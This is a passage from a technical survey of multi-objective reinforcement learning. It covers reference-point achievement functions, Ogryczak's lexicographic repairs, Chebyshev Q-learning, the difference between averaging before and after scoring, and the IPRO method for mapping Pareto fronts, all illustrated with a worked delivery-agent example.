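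The exchange rate also limits what the operator can obtain. At ρ = 0.05, no request leads to B while F is available, even though B is still Pareto optimal because F is less safe. Whatever the reference point, F's smallest surplus is at most 0.1 below B's, while its sum is always 9.9 higher. The higher sum adds 0.495 to F's score, so F stays ahead by at least 0.395. The augmented function can reach outcomes in a dent of the front, which a weighted sum misses. It fails to reach only those outcomes that another policy beats at an exchange rate better than 21 to 1.

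Wierzbicki regards this as an advantage. The 1998 survey argues that decision-makers usually don't mind a slight loss on one objective for a considerable gain on another, and that outcomes with bounded trade-offs are the ones that matter in practice. For a delivery firm with a rough idea of how safe it wants to be, F may well be the sensible choice. But if 3.95 is a legal minimum, F is unacceptable however fast it is, and the operator needs a hard constraint or a different score.

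The bound of 21 to 1 is less protective than it looks because it applies to a single pair of objectives. With ten objectives, gains on the other nine add up, so a gain of about 2.3 units on each is enough to outweigh the loss of one unit on the worst one.

The other is that the rate applies to surpluses in the units used in the formula, and many versions rescale them. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki recommend dividing each surplus by the distance between the requested level and an upper bound slightly above the best attainable value. An objective then counts for more the closer its requested level is to that bound. With an upper bound of 11 on both objectives and the request (9, 6), the speed surplus is divided by 2 and the safety surplus by 5. A now wins, whereas B wins without the rescaling. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki value this because it makes the result easier for the user to steer, since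 someone who asks for a speed of 9 probably cares a lot about speed. But the rescaling also changes the exchange rate from 21 units of speed per unit of safety to 8.4, and a user who sees only requests and results would not notice.

Even the meaning of ρ varies between papers. *Preference-Based Estimation of Achievement Scalarising Function Parameters via Ordinal Regression* (2026) uses the form

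s = (1 − ρ) × smallest weighted surplus + ρ × sum of weighted surpluses

and notes that ρ is generally close to zero. With equal weights, the exchange rate is then 1/ρ, or 20 to 1 at ρ = 0.05. This form shows how the augmented function relates to its neighbours. At ρ = 0 it is order-representing. At ρ = 1 it is a weighted sum, and the reference point no longer affects which policy wins.

### Ogryczak's objection and repairs

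With three or more objectives, the added sum can lead to a worse choice even when ρ is tiny. Suppose the operator of the delivery agent adds a target for cost, and all five policies fall 2 short of it. For the request of 5 on speed and 2 on safety, A, B, C and E now have the same smallest surplus, −2, so the sum alone decides between them. The sum is 2 for A, 1 for B and C, and 0 for E, so A is chosen for any small positive ρ, although it misses the safety level. Without the cost target, the choice was B, which meets both the speed and safety levels. Adding the cost target changed the choice even though all the policies are equal on cost.

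Ogryczak (2010), in *Ordered weighted enhancement of preference modeling in the reference point method*, objects to how the augmented function compares options when the worst objective has the same value for all of them. Maximising the smallest surplus protects the worst objective, and Ogryczak argues that in this case the function should protect the next worst. Instead, it compares the options by the added sum, which allows a large surplus on one objective to hide a shortfall on another.

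Ogryczak's *The Reference Point Method with Lexicographic Min-Ordering of Individual Achievements* gives a larger example with seven options and six objectives, where a score of 1 means that an option reaches the desired level. Five options score 1.2 on four objectives and 0.3 on the other two. A sixth scores 1.0 on five objectives and 0.3 on the last, and the seventh is dominated. Every option's lowest score is 0.3, so the sum decides. The first five win with 5.4 against 5.3, although each of them misses two levels and the sixth option misses only one. Removing the last objective, on which all seven options score 0.3, makes the sixth option the winner.

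Ogryczak's 2010 paper replaces the sum with an ordered weighted average. This method sorts each option's results from best to worst and applies the weights to places in this order rather than to particular objectives. The worst result receives the largest weight, the second worst the next largest, and so on.

In the delivery example, weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 give B a score of 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.7. A scores −1.0 and E scores −0.8, so B wins again. Ogryczak tests the method on a variant of the six-objective example, in which five options score 1.0 four times and 0.1 twice, while the balanced option scores 0.8 five times and 0.1 once. The weights rise from 0.02 for the best result to 0.5 for the worst. They give the five uneven options 0.325 each and the balanced one 0.45. (The paper prints 0.505 and 0.630, which don't match its weights, but the ranking is the same.)

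As Ogryczak acknowledges, the ordered average doesn't guarantee that an option meeting all the levels beats one that misses a level. With only two objectives, the augmented function is already an ordered average, with weight ρ on the better result and 1 + ρ on the worse, so switching to an ordered average doesn't change the comparison between B and F. Weights that rise gently even weaken the protection of the worst objective. With weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, six units on the best objective make up for one on the worst, so Ogryczak advises weights that rise steeply.

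To guarantee that targets come first, Ogryczak uses lexicographic rules, in which a later criterion matters only if all the earlier ones tie. The simplest version compares the smallest surpluses first and uses the sum only to break ties. It prefers B to F because B's smallest surplus, 0.05, is larger than F's, −0.05. But it doesn't solve the problem with the cost target, where the smallest surpluses tie and the sum again selects A.

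A fuller version of the smallest-surplus rule compares the smallest surplus, then the second smallest, then the third, until the options differ. With the cost target, A and B tie at −2, and B is preferred because its second-smallest surplus is 1 and A's is −1. According to Ogryczak, this is the only extension of the rule in which an objective never affects the choice between two options that are equal on it.

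The 2010 paper extends this approach to users who state two levels for each objective, a reservation level that they need and an aspiration level that they would like. Ogryczak splits each result into the shortfall below the reservation level, the shortfall between the two levels, and the surplus above the aspiration level. The method first minimises an ordered average of the shortfalls below the reservation levels. Among the options that tie, it minimises the shortfalls from the aspiration levels, and finally it increases the surpluses.

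Ogryczak proves that the selected option is always Pareto optimal. It meets all the reservation levels if any option does, and the same holds for the aspiration levels. The user can also obtain any Pareto optimal outcome by setting the aspiration levels to match it. No continuous score can offer all these guarantees together. The method avoids this impossibility result because it ranks options by three numbers in strict order of priority instead of merging them into one.

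A strict order of priority requires several maximisations in a row, which Lewandowski and Wierzbicki had hoped to avoid, and it makes the ranking sensitive to tiny differences. Suppose B falls 2.01 short of the cost target while the other policies still fall 2 short. The first comparison, of smallest surpluses, now eliminates B, and E wins on the second, so a difference of 0.01 in cost outweighs a full unit of safety. Under the ordered average, B's score drops only from −0.7 to −0.706, and B stays ahead of E.

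## 2013 to 2026: Chebyshev scoring in Q-learning and the problem of chance

Wierzbicki's staff could calculate the results of a plan before scoring it. A reinforcement-learning agent must estimate results while it is still acting, and chance can make the same policy turn out well on one run and badly on the next. Neither difference causes much trouble for a weighted sum, because the order of weighting, adding and averaging does not change the result. The order does matter for an achievement function, and algorithms that ignore it can learn the wrong policy.

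### Chebyshev Q-learning

Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for each combination of state and action. The entry, called a Q-value, estimates the discounted total reward the agent will earn if it takes that action now and the best-looking actions afterwards. After each step, the agent moves the entry for the action it has just taken part of the way towards

r + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state)

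where r is the reward it has just received. Suppose the old entry is 5, r is 1, γ is 0.9 and the highest Q-value in the next state is 10. The target is then 10, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the entry moves a tenth of the way, to 5.5. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but now and then it picks one at random to find out whether its estimates are wrong.

In 2013, Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extended this method to several objectives by keeping a separate table for each. Their agent repeats five steps:

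1. It looks up every action in all the tables, which gives an estimated return vector for each action.
2. It scores each vector by its weighted Chebyshev distance from a reference point z. This is the largest value of w × |z − Q| over the objectives, where w is the objective's weight. A lower score is better.
3. It takes the action with the lowest score, or occasionally a random one.
4. It receives one reward per objective and observes the new state.
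5. It finds the best-scoring action in the new state and uses that action's entries to update all the tables, so that every table describes the same future behaviour.

The agent sets the reference point z itself. For each objective, z is the best value seen so far plus a small constant τ, so it moves outwards as the agent finds better results. As long as z lies beyond all the estimates, the largest weighted shortfall equals the smallest weighted surplus with its sign reversed. The score is therefore an achievement function without the added sum, and its best policy may be only weakly Pareto optimal. As in the utopia-point methods of the 1970s, the reference point is unattainable. The user no longer specifies desired levels for the objectives and can adjust only the weights.

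A moving reference point can also change the ranking of policies during training. Suppose the operator of the delivery agent sets weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on safety, τ is 1, and the agent has tried every policy except D. The best values so far are 10 for speed and 6 for safety, so z is (11, 7). A's largest weighted shortfall is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 and B's is 0.6 × 5 = 3, so A ranks above B. When the agent discovers D, whose safety is 10, z moves to (11, 11). A's largest weighted shortfall rises to 4 while B's stays at 3, and B becomes the best policy.

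### Deep Sea Treasure and Mountain Car

Van Moffaert and colleagues compared Chebyshev with linear scoring on two standard test problems. In Deep Sea Treasure, the agent steers a submarine through a small grid with ten treasures on the seabed. The objectives are a valuable treasure and a short trip, but the more valuable treasures lie farther away. The nearest is worth 1 and takes one step to reach, while the richest is worth 124 and takes 19 steps. The shortest route to each treasure is Pareto optimal, and these ten policies form a front that bends inwards along its whole length, so linear scoring can find only the two ends.

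They measured success mainly by hypervolume, the size of the region that a set of policies dominates, measured from a fixed point worse than all of them. This point is also called a reference point, but it is unrelated to requested levels. For the delivery agent, with (0, 0) as the fixed point, policies A and D together dominate an area of 19. Adding B and C raises it to 40 because they fill in the region between the extremes.

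For Deep Sea Treasure, the researchers measured hypervolume from a reference point of 25 steps and a treasure of 0. Linear scoring found the nearest and the richest treasure, for a total hypervolume of 762. The richest contributes a rectangle of 6 × 124, because its trip is 6 steps shorter than the 25-step reference, and the nearest adds a strip of 18 × 1. Chebyshev scoring found eight of the ten optimal policies and averaged a hypervolume of 938.29 over 50 trials.

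In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley while minimising time, accelerations and reversals. The front contains 470 policies and has both outward and inward bends. Across 64 weight settings, Chebyshev scoring found 38 undominated policies with a hypervolume of about 23.0 million, and linear scoring found 25 with a hypervolume of about 15.7 million. Under most weight settings, the linear agent never got the car out of the valley within the 500-step limit. The Chebyshev agent usually did, except under some settings with a weight below 0.2 on time.

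Van Moffaert and colleagues also see it as a strength that their method depends less on the weights. With fixed weights of 0.4 on time and 0.6 on treasure, the linear agent always went for the richest treasure, whereas the Chebyshev agent learned six different optimal policies in a single training run. This is useful for someone who wants a varied collection, but less useful for someone who chose those weights to get a particular compromise, since the weights are the user's only control and they didn't determine which of the six policies the agent produced.

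### The 2025 re-test

In November 2025, *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* repeated the comparison with tuned settings and ten trials per method. It added Pareto Q-learning, which learns many policies in one run because it stores sets of undominated return vectors instead of reducing each action to a score. The results on Deep Sea Treasure were as follows.

| Method | Hypervolume | Optimal policies found |
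|---|---|---|
| Linear scoring | 777.66 | 2 |
| Chebyshev scoring | 779.28 | 3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 801.82 | 9 |
| Complete front | 801.84 | 10 |

These hypervolumes cannot be compared with those from 2013, because the re-test discounted the rewards and used a different reference point. Comparing the number of policies is still valid, and Chebyshev scoring found three in the re-test, down from eight in 2013. Both scoring methods found other policies during training but did not retain them.

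The table also shows that hypervolume can depend very little on the middle of a front. Two of the ten policies together reach 97% of the maximum, because the richest treasure alone accounts for most of the area.

The other test, Four-Room, asks the agent to collect three kinds of shapes on its way to a goal. Linear scoring did better, with a hypervolume of 71.38 and 12 solutions, compared with 49 and 9 for Chebyshev scoring (the paper's text gives 14 and 11 solutions). The two methods found entirely different solutions. Linear scoring mostly collected red circles, while Chebyshev scoring mostly balanced green triangles against blue squares. The true front is unknown, so we cannot tell how much of it either method missed. Pareto Q-learning could not handle the number of states. The paper concludes that performance is "highly dependent on the environment and the shape of the Pareto front".

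In theory, Chebyshev scoring can reach any Pareto optimal policy with the right weights. The disappointing result may be partly due to the grid of weights, which can miss some policies. But the algorithm also has a flaw that no choice of weights can fix.

### Rewards already earned

Suppose an agent has earned rewards of (5, 0) on two objectives so far and can finish by adding either (0, 4) or (3, 1). The user wants the smaller of the two objectives' totals to be as large as possible.

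If the agent scores only future rewards, (0, 4) gets 0 and (3, 1) gets 1, so it chooses (3, 1). But the complete totals are (5, 4) and (8, 1), which score 4 and 1. The agent should have chosen (0, 4), because it already had 5 of the first objective and none of the second.

A weighted sum never causes this mistake, because past rewards add the same amount to the score of every option. The 2013 algorithm can make it because its tables cover only future rewards. A submarine that has already travelled for ten steps therefore chooses its next move as if those steps had taken no time.

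The usual remedy is to add the accrued reward to the state. An agent that arrives at a crossing with (5, 0) is then in a different state from one that arrives at the same crossing with (0, 5), and it can learn to act differently. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give the exact rule for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Leaving out discounting, the value V of being in state s with accrued reward R and t steps left is

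V(s, R, 0) = score of R

V(s, R, t) = highest average of V(s′, R + r, t − 1) over the available actions

where r is the reward for the action and s′ is the next state. The score enters only once, at the end, when R contains everything the agent has earned. Before that, the rule just passes the running total along. The agent must also know how many steps are left, since catching up on a neglected objective takes time.

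Adding the accrued reward to the state makes the table much larger. If the accrued reward can take 100 values on each objective, each original state becomes 10,000 states with two objectives and a million with three.

### Averaging before or after scoring

Suppose each policy of the delivery agent earns the same return vector on every run. Before each run, the agent tosses a fair coin and follows A (10, 1) on heads and D (1, 10) on tails. Is this better or worse than always following B (6, 4)?

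With the reference point (0, 0), the answer depends on when the scoring takes place:

- Scalarised expected return (SER) averages first. The average of A and D is (5.5, 5.5), so the coin toss scores 5.5. B scores 4.
- Expected scalarised return (ESR) scores each run first. A run of A scores 1 and so does a run of D, so the coin toss scores 1. B still scores 4.

The coin toss wins under SER but loses badly under ESR, because it is balanced only on average and each run is either reckless or extremely slow.

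The right criterion depends on the purpose. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, illustrate SER with a commuter who wants shorter travel times and can tolerate an occasional traffic jam. Their example for ESR is a patient whose treatment has to balance a cure against side effects. A good average across other patients does not help that patient. A delivery firm might reasonably use SER for fuel costs, but an average safety of 5.5 does not protect people on the road during a run of A.

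The two criteria always agree for weighted sums. For the smallest surplus and any other concave score (one whose graph never curves upwards), Peng and colleagues note that ESR is never higher than SER. The average return of an agent trained on averages can therefore score higher than any of its individual runs. The earlier sections used average return vectors, so all their guarantees concern SER.

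### What an ordinary reward cannot express

These complications are difficult to avoid by designing a single reward that makes the agent pursue the requested levels. Scoring the averages by smallest surplus gives A and D a score of 1 each and a coin toss between them a score of 5.5. No ordinary reward can produce that ranking, because under any such reward the return from the coin toss is the average of the returns from A and D, so it cannot be higher than both.

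*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a reward that depends only on the current state and action can rank all policies in the same order as a rule combining several objectives only if that rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, no such reward can therefore reproduce the rankings produced by maximising the worst objective, counting how many thresholds a policy meets, or maximising one objective once another has reached a required level. One trivial case is a task in which the same objective is always the worst, so the others never matter.

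The theorem is about the ranking of all policies. Some reward can always make one particular policy optimal if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate consider this too weak a standard, because the agent rarely finds the best policy in a complex task, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly. A practical objection is that the engineer must already know which policy to choose before designing a reward for it.

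They prove a similar limit for scoring individual runs. If γ is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, their totals can differ only by a constant factor and a constant shift. A designer therefore can't create a new reward whose total is a nonlinear function of the original total, for example to make the agent cautious.

Both results assume the agent's states are left as they are. Adding the accrued reward to the state removes the obstacle for ESR in tasks that end. The designer can then set the reward to zero until the last step and give the score of the complete total as the final reward. This doesn't work for SER, because the score applies to an average over many runs, which the record of a single run doesn't contain.

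### Randomising removes the bend

Under SER, the coin toss also changes the shape of the front. If the agent follows A with probability 5/9 and D with probability 4/9, its average speed is (5 × 10 + 4 × 1)/9 = 6 and its average safety is (5 × 1 + 4 × 10)/9 = 5. This mixture (6, 5) dominates B (6, 4). Reversing the probabilities gives (5, 6), which dominates C (4, 6). B and C, the balanced policies that could not be selected with any weights, are therefore no longer Pareto optimal, and the front becomes the straight line from A to D.

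More generally, Qiu and colleagues prove that if policies may randomise, the attainable return vectors form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. Weighted sums with positive weights then reach every Pareto optimal policy. The Pareto front lies on the polytope's boundary, where edges join neighbouring policies, and *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) uses this structure to search for the front.

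Randomising can also help with achievement functions. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that searching only among deterministic policies is not enough for a concave fairness score.

This weakens the argument for reference points that is based on inward bends, but a flat front causes another problem. Speed and safety add up to 11 for every mixture of A and D. With equal weights the mixtures all tie, so the algorithm may return any of them, and unequal weights select only A or D. The operator therefore can't use weights to specify the mixture worth (6, 5).

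A reference point can single out one mixture. If the operator asks for (6, 5), the mixture that gives (6, 5) has a smallest surplus of 0. Any other mixture gains on one objective exactly what it loses on the other, so its smallest surplus is negative. An unattainable reference point also singles out one mixture. For example, (7, 8) adds up to 15, which is 4 more than any mixture offers, and the best-scoring mixture gives (5, 6), falling short by 2 on each objective.

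Qiu and colleagues make this point with two actions worth (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). They fix the reference point at the ideal point, or just beyond it, and vary the Chebyshev weights. For example, with the ideal point (0.8, 0.8) and weights of 1/3 and 2/3, the best mixture is worth (0.4, 0.6), because its weighted shortfalls are equal. Each mixture is the best one for some choice of weights, so the user regains control over the result, but by choosing weights rather than stating the desired levels.

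Ding and colleagues point out, however, that some applications allow only deterministic policies, which rules out mixtures. Under ESR, a coin toss between two complete policies can never score higher than the better of the two. With the reference point (0, 0), the mixture that averages (6, 5) scores 1 on every run, while B scores 4. The inward bend therefore remains a problem whenever individual runs matter.

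### Space Traders

Adding the accrued reward to the state doesn't solve SER when actions have uncertain results. Ding and colleagues demonstrate this with Space Traders, a task small enough to check by hand. A ship carries goods from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. On each leg it can take a slow but certain indirect route, a faster direct route that succeeds 90% of the time, or an instant teleporter that succeeds 85% of the time. The agent should take as little time as possible while completing at least 88% of its missions.

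Of the nine deterministic policies, the five that use the teleporter complete at most 85% of their missions, which rules them out. The other four are as follows.

| Way out | Way back | Missions completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 100% | 22.0 |
| Indirect | Direct | 90% | 19.9 |
| Direct | Indirect | 90% | 14.5 |
| Direct | Direct | 81% | 12.6 |

The best policy is to fly out directly and return indirectly. In 20 training runs of 20,000 missions each, a multi-objective Q-learning agent found this policy once. In 13 runs it settled on the indirect route out and the direct route back, which is more than five time units slower. When the learning rate was gradually reduced to zero to suppress random fluctuations, the agent chose that slower policy in all 20 runs.

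The mistake arises at planet B. The direct route home from there succeeds 90% of the time, which is above the required 88%, and it is faster than the indirect route, so the agent always returns directly. If it also flew out directly, only 81% of missions would succeed, so it learns to take the slow route out. To do better, the agent would have to take into account, when choosing a route at planet B, the ships that never arrived. It can't do this from its accrued reward, because the reward for success comes only at the end of the mission.

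Ding and colleagues tried three remedies, each with the decreasing learning rate. The table shows in how many of 20 runs the agent found the best policy, on the original task and on two variants. One variant adds a stage to the direct route out, and the other swaps the times of the two legs.

| Method | Original | Extra stage | Times swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 0 | not tested | not tested |
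| Penalty for losing a ship | 20 | 0 | not tested |
| Statistics from all missions | 20 | not tested | 0 |
| Choosing a whole policy in advance | 20 | 20 | 19 |

The penalty works on the original task because it lowers the average accrued reward of ships that flew out directly, which gives the agent a signal at planet B. With the extra stage, this information is again unavailable to the agent. The method that collects statistics from all missions underestimates how often the agent's policy gets ships to planet B, because it includes missions on which the agent was trying random actions.

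Choosing a complete policy before departure avoids the problem, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With three actions, two states give 9 policies and 20 states give about 3.5 billion. The method is also sensitive to noise. With a constant learning rate, it found the best policy in only 14, 10 and 13 of 20 runs on the three versions of the task. In one run, a lucky streak of missions raised the estimate for the direct–direct policy above the threshold, and the agent temporarily ranked it first.

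Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring rule, which treats 87.9% and 88.1% as completely different. Chebyshev scoring has no such jump, so small errors would matter less. But the missing ships would still be a problem, because any non-linear score of an average depends on runs that the agent can't observe from its current state.

Methods that adjust the whole policy can avoid this problem. Skalse and Abate observe that if the score is a smooth function of the average returns, the agent can calculate which small change to its policy would raise the score most. Qiu and colleagues developed an algorithm with a guarantee for Chebyshev scoring, which isn't smooth. It alternates between shifting weight towards the objective with the largest weighted shortfall and improving the policy for the resulting weighted sum. It also trains a separate policy for each objective to estimate the ideal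 point. The number of runs it needs grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many runs. The guarantee covers only randomised policies, and their paper leaves finding an efficient method for deterministic ones as an open question.

### Learning to score every run

ESR is easier in one respect, because the only thing the agent needs to remember about the past is its accrued reward. Adding this reward to the state makes the state space much larger, so Peng and colleagues reduce it by rounding the accrued reward down to a grid. If the score has no sudden jumps, a fine enough grid guarantees a policy within any chosen distance of the best one. Computation time still grows exponentially with the number of objectives, and the method needs a model of the environment, which a companion algorithm can learn.

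They tested it on a simulated taxi that serves several queues of passengers, with one objective per queue. One score was the return of the worst-served queue, which equals the smallest surplus when the reference point is zero. The best of the other methods was usually one that trains a separate policy for each queue and switches between them at fixed intervals. The table gives averages over ten random starts.

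| Queues | Peng and colleagues | Best other method | Linear scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00 | 4.07 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.03 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.70 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.70 | 0 | 0 |

Linear scoring always left at least one queue without service. The new method was clearly ahead with four or five queues but behind with two. An optimal policy could not have lost to a simpler one, so the guarantee evidently didn't carry over to this experiment, which used a coarser grid than the theory requires. On another score, based on the product of the returns, the method won with any number of queues. The taxi environment is deterministic, so the experiment tests whether the agent uses its accrued reward well, but not how it copes with bad luck.

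In *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2026) included a task with a lot of chance. Their agent uses a neural network instead of a table, and it predicts a distribution of return vectors for each action instead of an average. Before acting, it adds its accrued reward to every possible outcome, scores the totals and averages the scores. For the coin toss between A and D, it would predict (10, 1) and (1, 10) with equal probability and compute the correct ESR of 1, which an agent that stored only the average, (5.5, 5.5), could not do.

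The random task was Fishwood, where the score is essentially the smaller of one return and half the other. The new agent learned a good policy in fewer than 100,000 steps, while the better of two earlier ESR methods needed more than 200,000 to reach a similar score. On Fruit Tree, which had two objectives and used the smaller return as the score, the new agent reached a median of 4.11 over five trials, compared with 3.07 and 2.04 for the earlier methods after the same amount of training.

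Chouaki and colleagues also trained agents for five scores at once. Each agent learned from the experience of the others, so the five together used no more steps than five separate training runs. This shared training raised the Fruit Tree result from 4.11 to about 4.8, and across two tasks it beat the earlier methods on nine of ten scores. Five of these scores measured the squared distance from the ideal point, much like the utopia-point methods. On the one covering all three objectives of Four-Room, where 0 is perfect, shared training reached about −0.5 and the best earlier method reached −2.46.

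The theory behind the algorithm is less convincing than these results. According to the paper's main theorem, each update shrinks the error by a factor of γK, where K is the steepest slope of the score. This is false even for a single objective scored at half its value, where K is 1/2 but the error shrinks only by a factor of γ. The proof of convergence therefore doesn't hold as stated.

Predicting whole distributions also takes a lot of computation. If each objective has 21 possible values, the network has to assign probabilities to 441 outcomes per action for two objectives, 9,261 for three and more than four million for five.

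## 2024 to 2025: reference points as queries that map the Pareto front

The algorithms so far train an agent for one score at a time, which suits a user who already knows what to ask for. If the user hasn't yet stated a preference, an engineer may want to map the whole Pareto front so that the user can choose from it later. The usual strategy is decomposition, which *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (Felten, Talbi and Danoy, 2023) describes as splitting the problem into many single-objective ones, each with its own weights and aimed at a different part of the front. But someone has to pick the weights, and the 2025 re-test on Deep Sea Treasure showed how many policies a grid of weights can miss. The search also gives no indication of how much of the front it has missed.

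Röpke and colleagues released Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO) in 2024 and published it in 2025. IPRO uses reference points instead of weights and sets them itself, so they no longer express anyone's preferences. It uses each point to query whether any policy beats that point on every objective. Either answer rules out part of the space where undiscovered policies could lie. A related method from 2010 narrowed the space this way in general optimisation. Röpke and colleagues add a new rule for choosing the queries, proofs that the search converges and a procedure for correcting wrong answers.

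### The search on the delivery example

IPRO starts by training one agent purely for speed and another purely for safety. In the delivery example this gives A (10, 1) and D (1, 10), and with them the ideal point (10, 10). It also finds the lowest possible value of each objective, here 1 and 1. These minima can lie below the nadir point but never above it, so the box from (1, 1) to (10, 10) contains the whole front. (The proofs place the lower corner slightly further down, so that every policy on the front strictly beats it.)

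In computer science, an oracle is a procedure that an algorithm calls without depending on how it works inside. IPRO's Pareto oracle takes a reference point and either returns a policy that beats it on every objective or reports that none exists. The returned policy must be at least weakly Pareto optimal.

Suppose the query (1, 1) returns B (6, 4). This rules out two regions. Vectors no better than B on either objective need no further search. Vectors with both a speed above 6 and a safety above 4 are unattainable, because otherwise B would not be weakly Pareto optimal. Two rectangles remain, one from (1, 4) to (6, 10) and one from (6, 1) to (10, 4). The lower-left corner of each rectangle is a candidate for the next query, and the upper-right corner is the best that a policy inside it could achieve.

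With two objectives, IPRO queries the largest rectangle first. The rectangle above (1, 4) has an area of 30 and the other an area of 12, so the next query is (1, 4), which returns C (4, 6). Three smaller rectangles are left, with lower corners at (6, 1), (1, 6) and (4, 4). No policy beats any of these corners on both objectives, so all three queries fail. Each failure closes a whole rectangle, and the search ends when none are left.

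| Query | Result | Largest possible gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A and D | 9 |
| (1, 1) | B | 5 |
| (1, 4) | C | 3 |
| (6, 1) | None | 3 |
| (1, 6) | None | 2 |
| (4, 4) | None | 0 |

The last column shows how much the user could lose by stopping at that point. IPRO takes the upper corner of each open rectangle, measures how far the nearest known policy falls short of it on that policy's worst objective, and reports the largest shortfall. After B, for example, the upper corner (6, 10) is 5 points faster than D and equally safe, so for any policy not yet found, some known policy is at most 5 points worse on any objective. The largest shortfall never grows, so the user can stop once it is small enough.

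The five queries found both balanced policies, which no choice of weights could have done, and showed that there was nothing else to find.

With three or more objectives, the open regions overlap, so a single policy can beat several corners at once and IPRO has to update all of them. It then uses a heuristic to choose the query that could add the most hypervolume.

### The worst case

The user sets a tolerance τ, and the search stops once the gap is no larger than τ. For each objective, let k be the width of the box divided by τ, rounded up. Röpke and colleagues prove that with d objectives the number of queries is at most

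k₁ × k₂ × … × k_d − (k₁ − 1) × (k₂ − 1) × … × (k_d − 1)

The delivery box is 9 units wide on both objectives. With a tolerance of 1, the limit is 9 × 9 − 8 × 8 = 17 queries, and the search needed five.

The figure of 17 comes from dividing the box into a 9 × 9 grid of unit squares. In the worst case every query succeeds, because a failure closes a region without opening new ones. Each success lands in a different square, and no occupied square can lie both above and to the right of another, since its policy would then be better on both objectives. At most 17 squares can meet this condition, the same number as in the top row and right-hand column together (9 + 9 − 1).

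For a fixed number of objectives, the limit on queries is a polynomial in 1/τ. Halving the tolerance in the delivery example raises it from 17 to 35. The number of objectives matters much more, because the limit grows exponentially with it. With the same ranges and a tolerance of 1, the limit is 217 queries for three objectives, 2,465 for four and 26,281 for five, and in reinforcement learning each query is a training run.

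### Oracles built from achievement functions

Röpke and colleagues define two oracles, one for each class of achievement function. An order-representing function, such as the smallest surplus, gives a weak oracle. A query to this oracle succeeds only if the highest score is positive. For the query (4, 4), policies B and C both score 0 and all others score less, so the query fails.

A weak oracle can return a dominated policy. B and C tie for the query (1, 1), so suppose the oracle had returned C. One of the next corners is then (4, 1), where B and E both have a smallest surplus of 2, and the oracle may return E (6, 3), which B dominates. But the corner (4, 3) stays open, and querying it finds B, so the search loses only one query.

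Repeated losses of this kind could be more serious. A weak oracle may, by definition, return E, then policies with the same speed and safety of 3.5, 3.75, 3.875 and so on, without ever reaching B's safety of 4. The 2025 convergence proof excludes this by assuming that every undiscovered Pareto optimal policy will eventually be the answer to some query. *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026), a doctoral thesis that revises the theory, replaces this assumption with two others. The search must keep returning to regions where the gap is still large, and each such visit must have some minimum chance of real progress. Otherwise, Röpke warns, the search can keep making smaller and smaller improvements while it remains far from the true front. Even under these assumptions, the weak oracle finds the exact front only in the limit.

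The second oracle, the approximate oracle, uses an order-approximating function such as the augmented Chebyshev function. It returns only Pareto optimal policies, but the sign of its score is less reliable. For the query (4, 4) with ρ = 0.05, B has a smallest surplus of 0 and a total surplus of 2, so it scores 0.1. The positive score suggests that B is new, but IPRO has already found B and used it to construct this corner. Röpke notes that the search could cycle in this way.

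The remedy is to add the tolerance τ to each coordinate of the reference point. With τ = 1, the oracle scores policies against (5, 5) instead of (4, 4). B and C now each have one surplus of 1 and one of −1, so both score −1. Every other policy scores lower, so the failure is clear.

The tolerance has to be large enough to make up for the function's blurred boundary. Röpke and colleagues prove that a large enough value always exists but say it can be hard to calculate. As an alternative, they suggest using the augmented function without shifting the reference point, which gives up the guarantee.

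### Constraints instead of a score

A third kind of oracle does without an achievement function. For the reference point (r₁, r₂), it solves the problem

maximise speed + safety

subject to speed ≥ r₁ + τ and safety ≥ r₂ + τ

If no policy meets both constraints, the oracle returns nothing. Otherwise, it returns a policy in the target region. This policy is Pareto optimal because any policy that dominated it would meet the same constraints and have a higher sum. This works for any positive tolerance.

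The oracle can provide both guarantees, which no continuous score can do, because it doesn't score policies outside the target region. This would be unhelpful to a user whose request is unattainable, since an achievement function would at least return the nearest available policy. IPRO doesn't need that policy, because it uses only the fact that the query failed.

With the constrained oracle, IPRO can also miss a Pareto optimal return vector by more than the tolerance τ. This contradicts the statement by Röpke and colleagues that when the search ends, every Pareto optimal return vector lies within τ of one that IPRO has found, measured in both directions on every objective. Suppose the delivery example also includes a policy G, worth (4.5, 4.5). It is Pareto optimal because B is less safe and C is slower. With τ = 1, the query (1, 1) can return B, whose sum of 10 is higher than G's 9. The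 query (1, 4) then returns C, and (4, 4) fails because G doesn't reach (5, 5). The search ends without finding G, although G differs from both B and C by 1.5 on one objective.

The error is to treat "at most τ better than a known policy" as "at most τ away from it". The thesis contains the same error. The one-sided guarantee still holds, so anyone who would have chosen G can take B instead and lose only half a point of safety. But B is also 1.5 points faster than G, so the map can leave out compromises that differ noticeably from those it shows.

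### Where the optimisation is easy and where it is hard

All three oracles leave open how to find the best policy for a query. The difficulty depends mostly on whether the agent may randomise.

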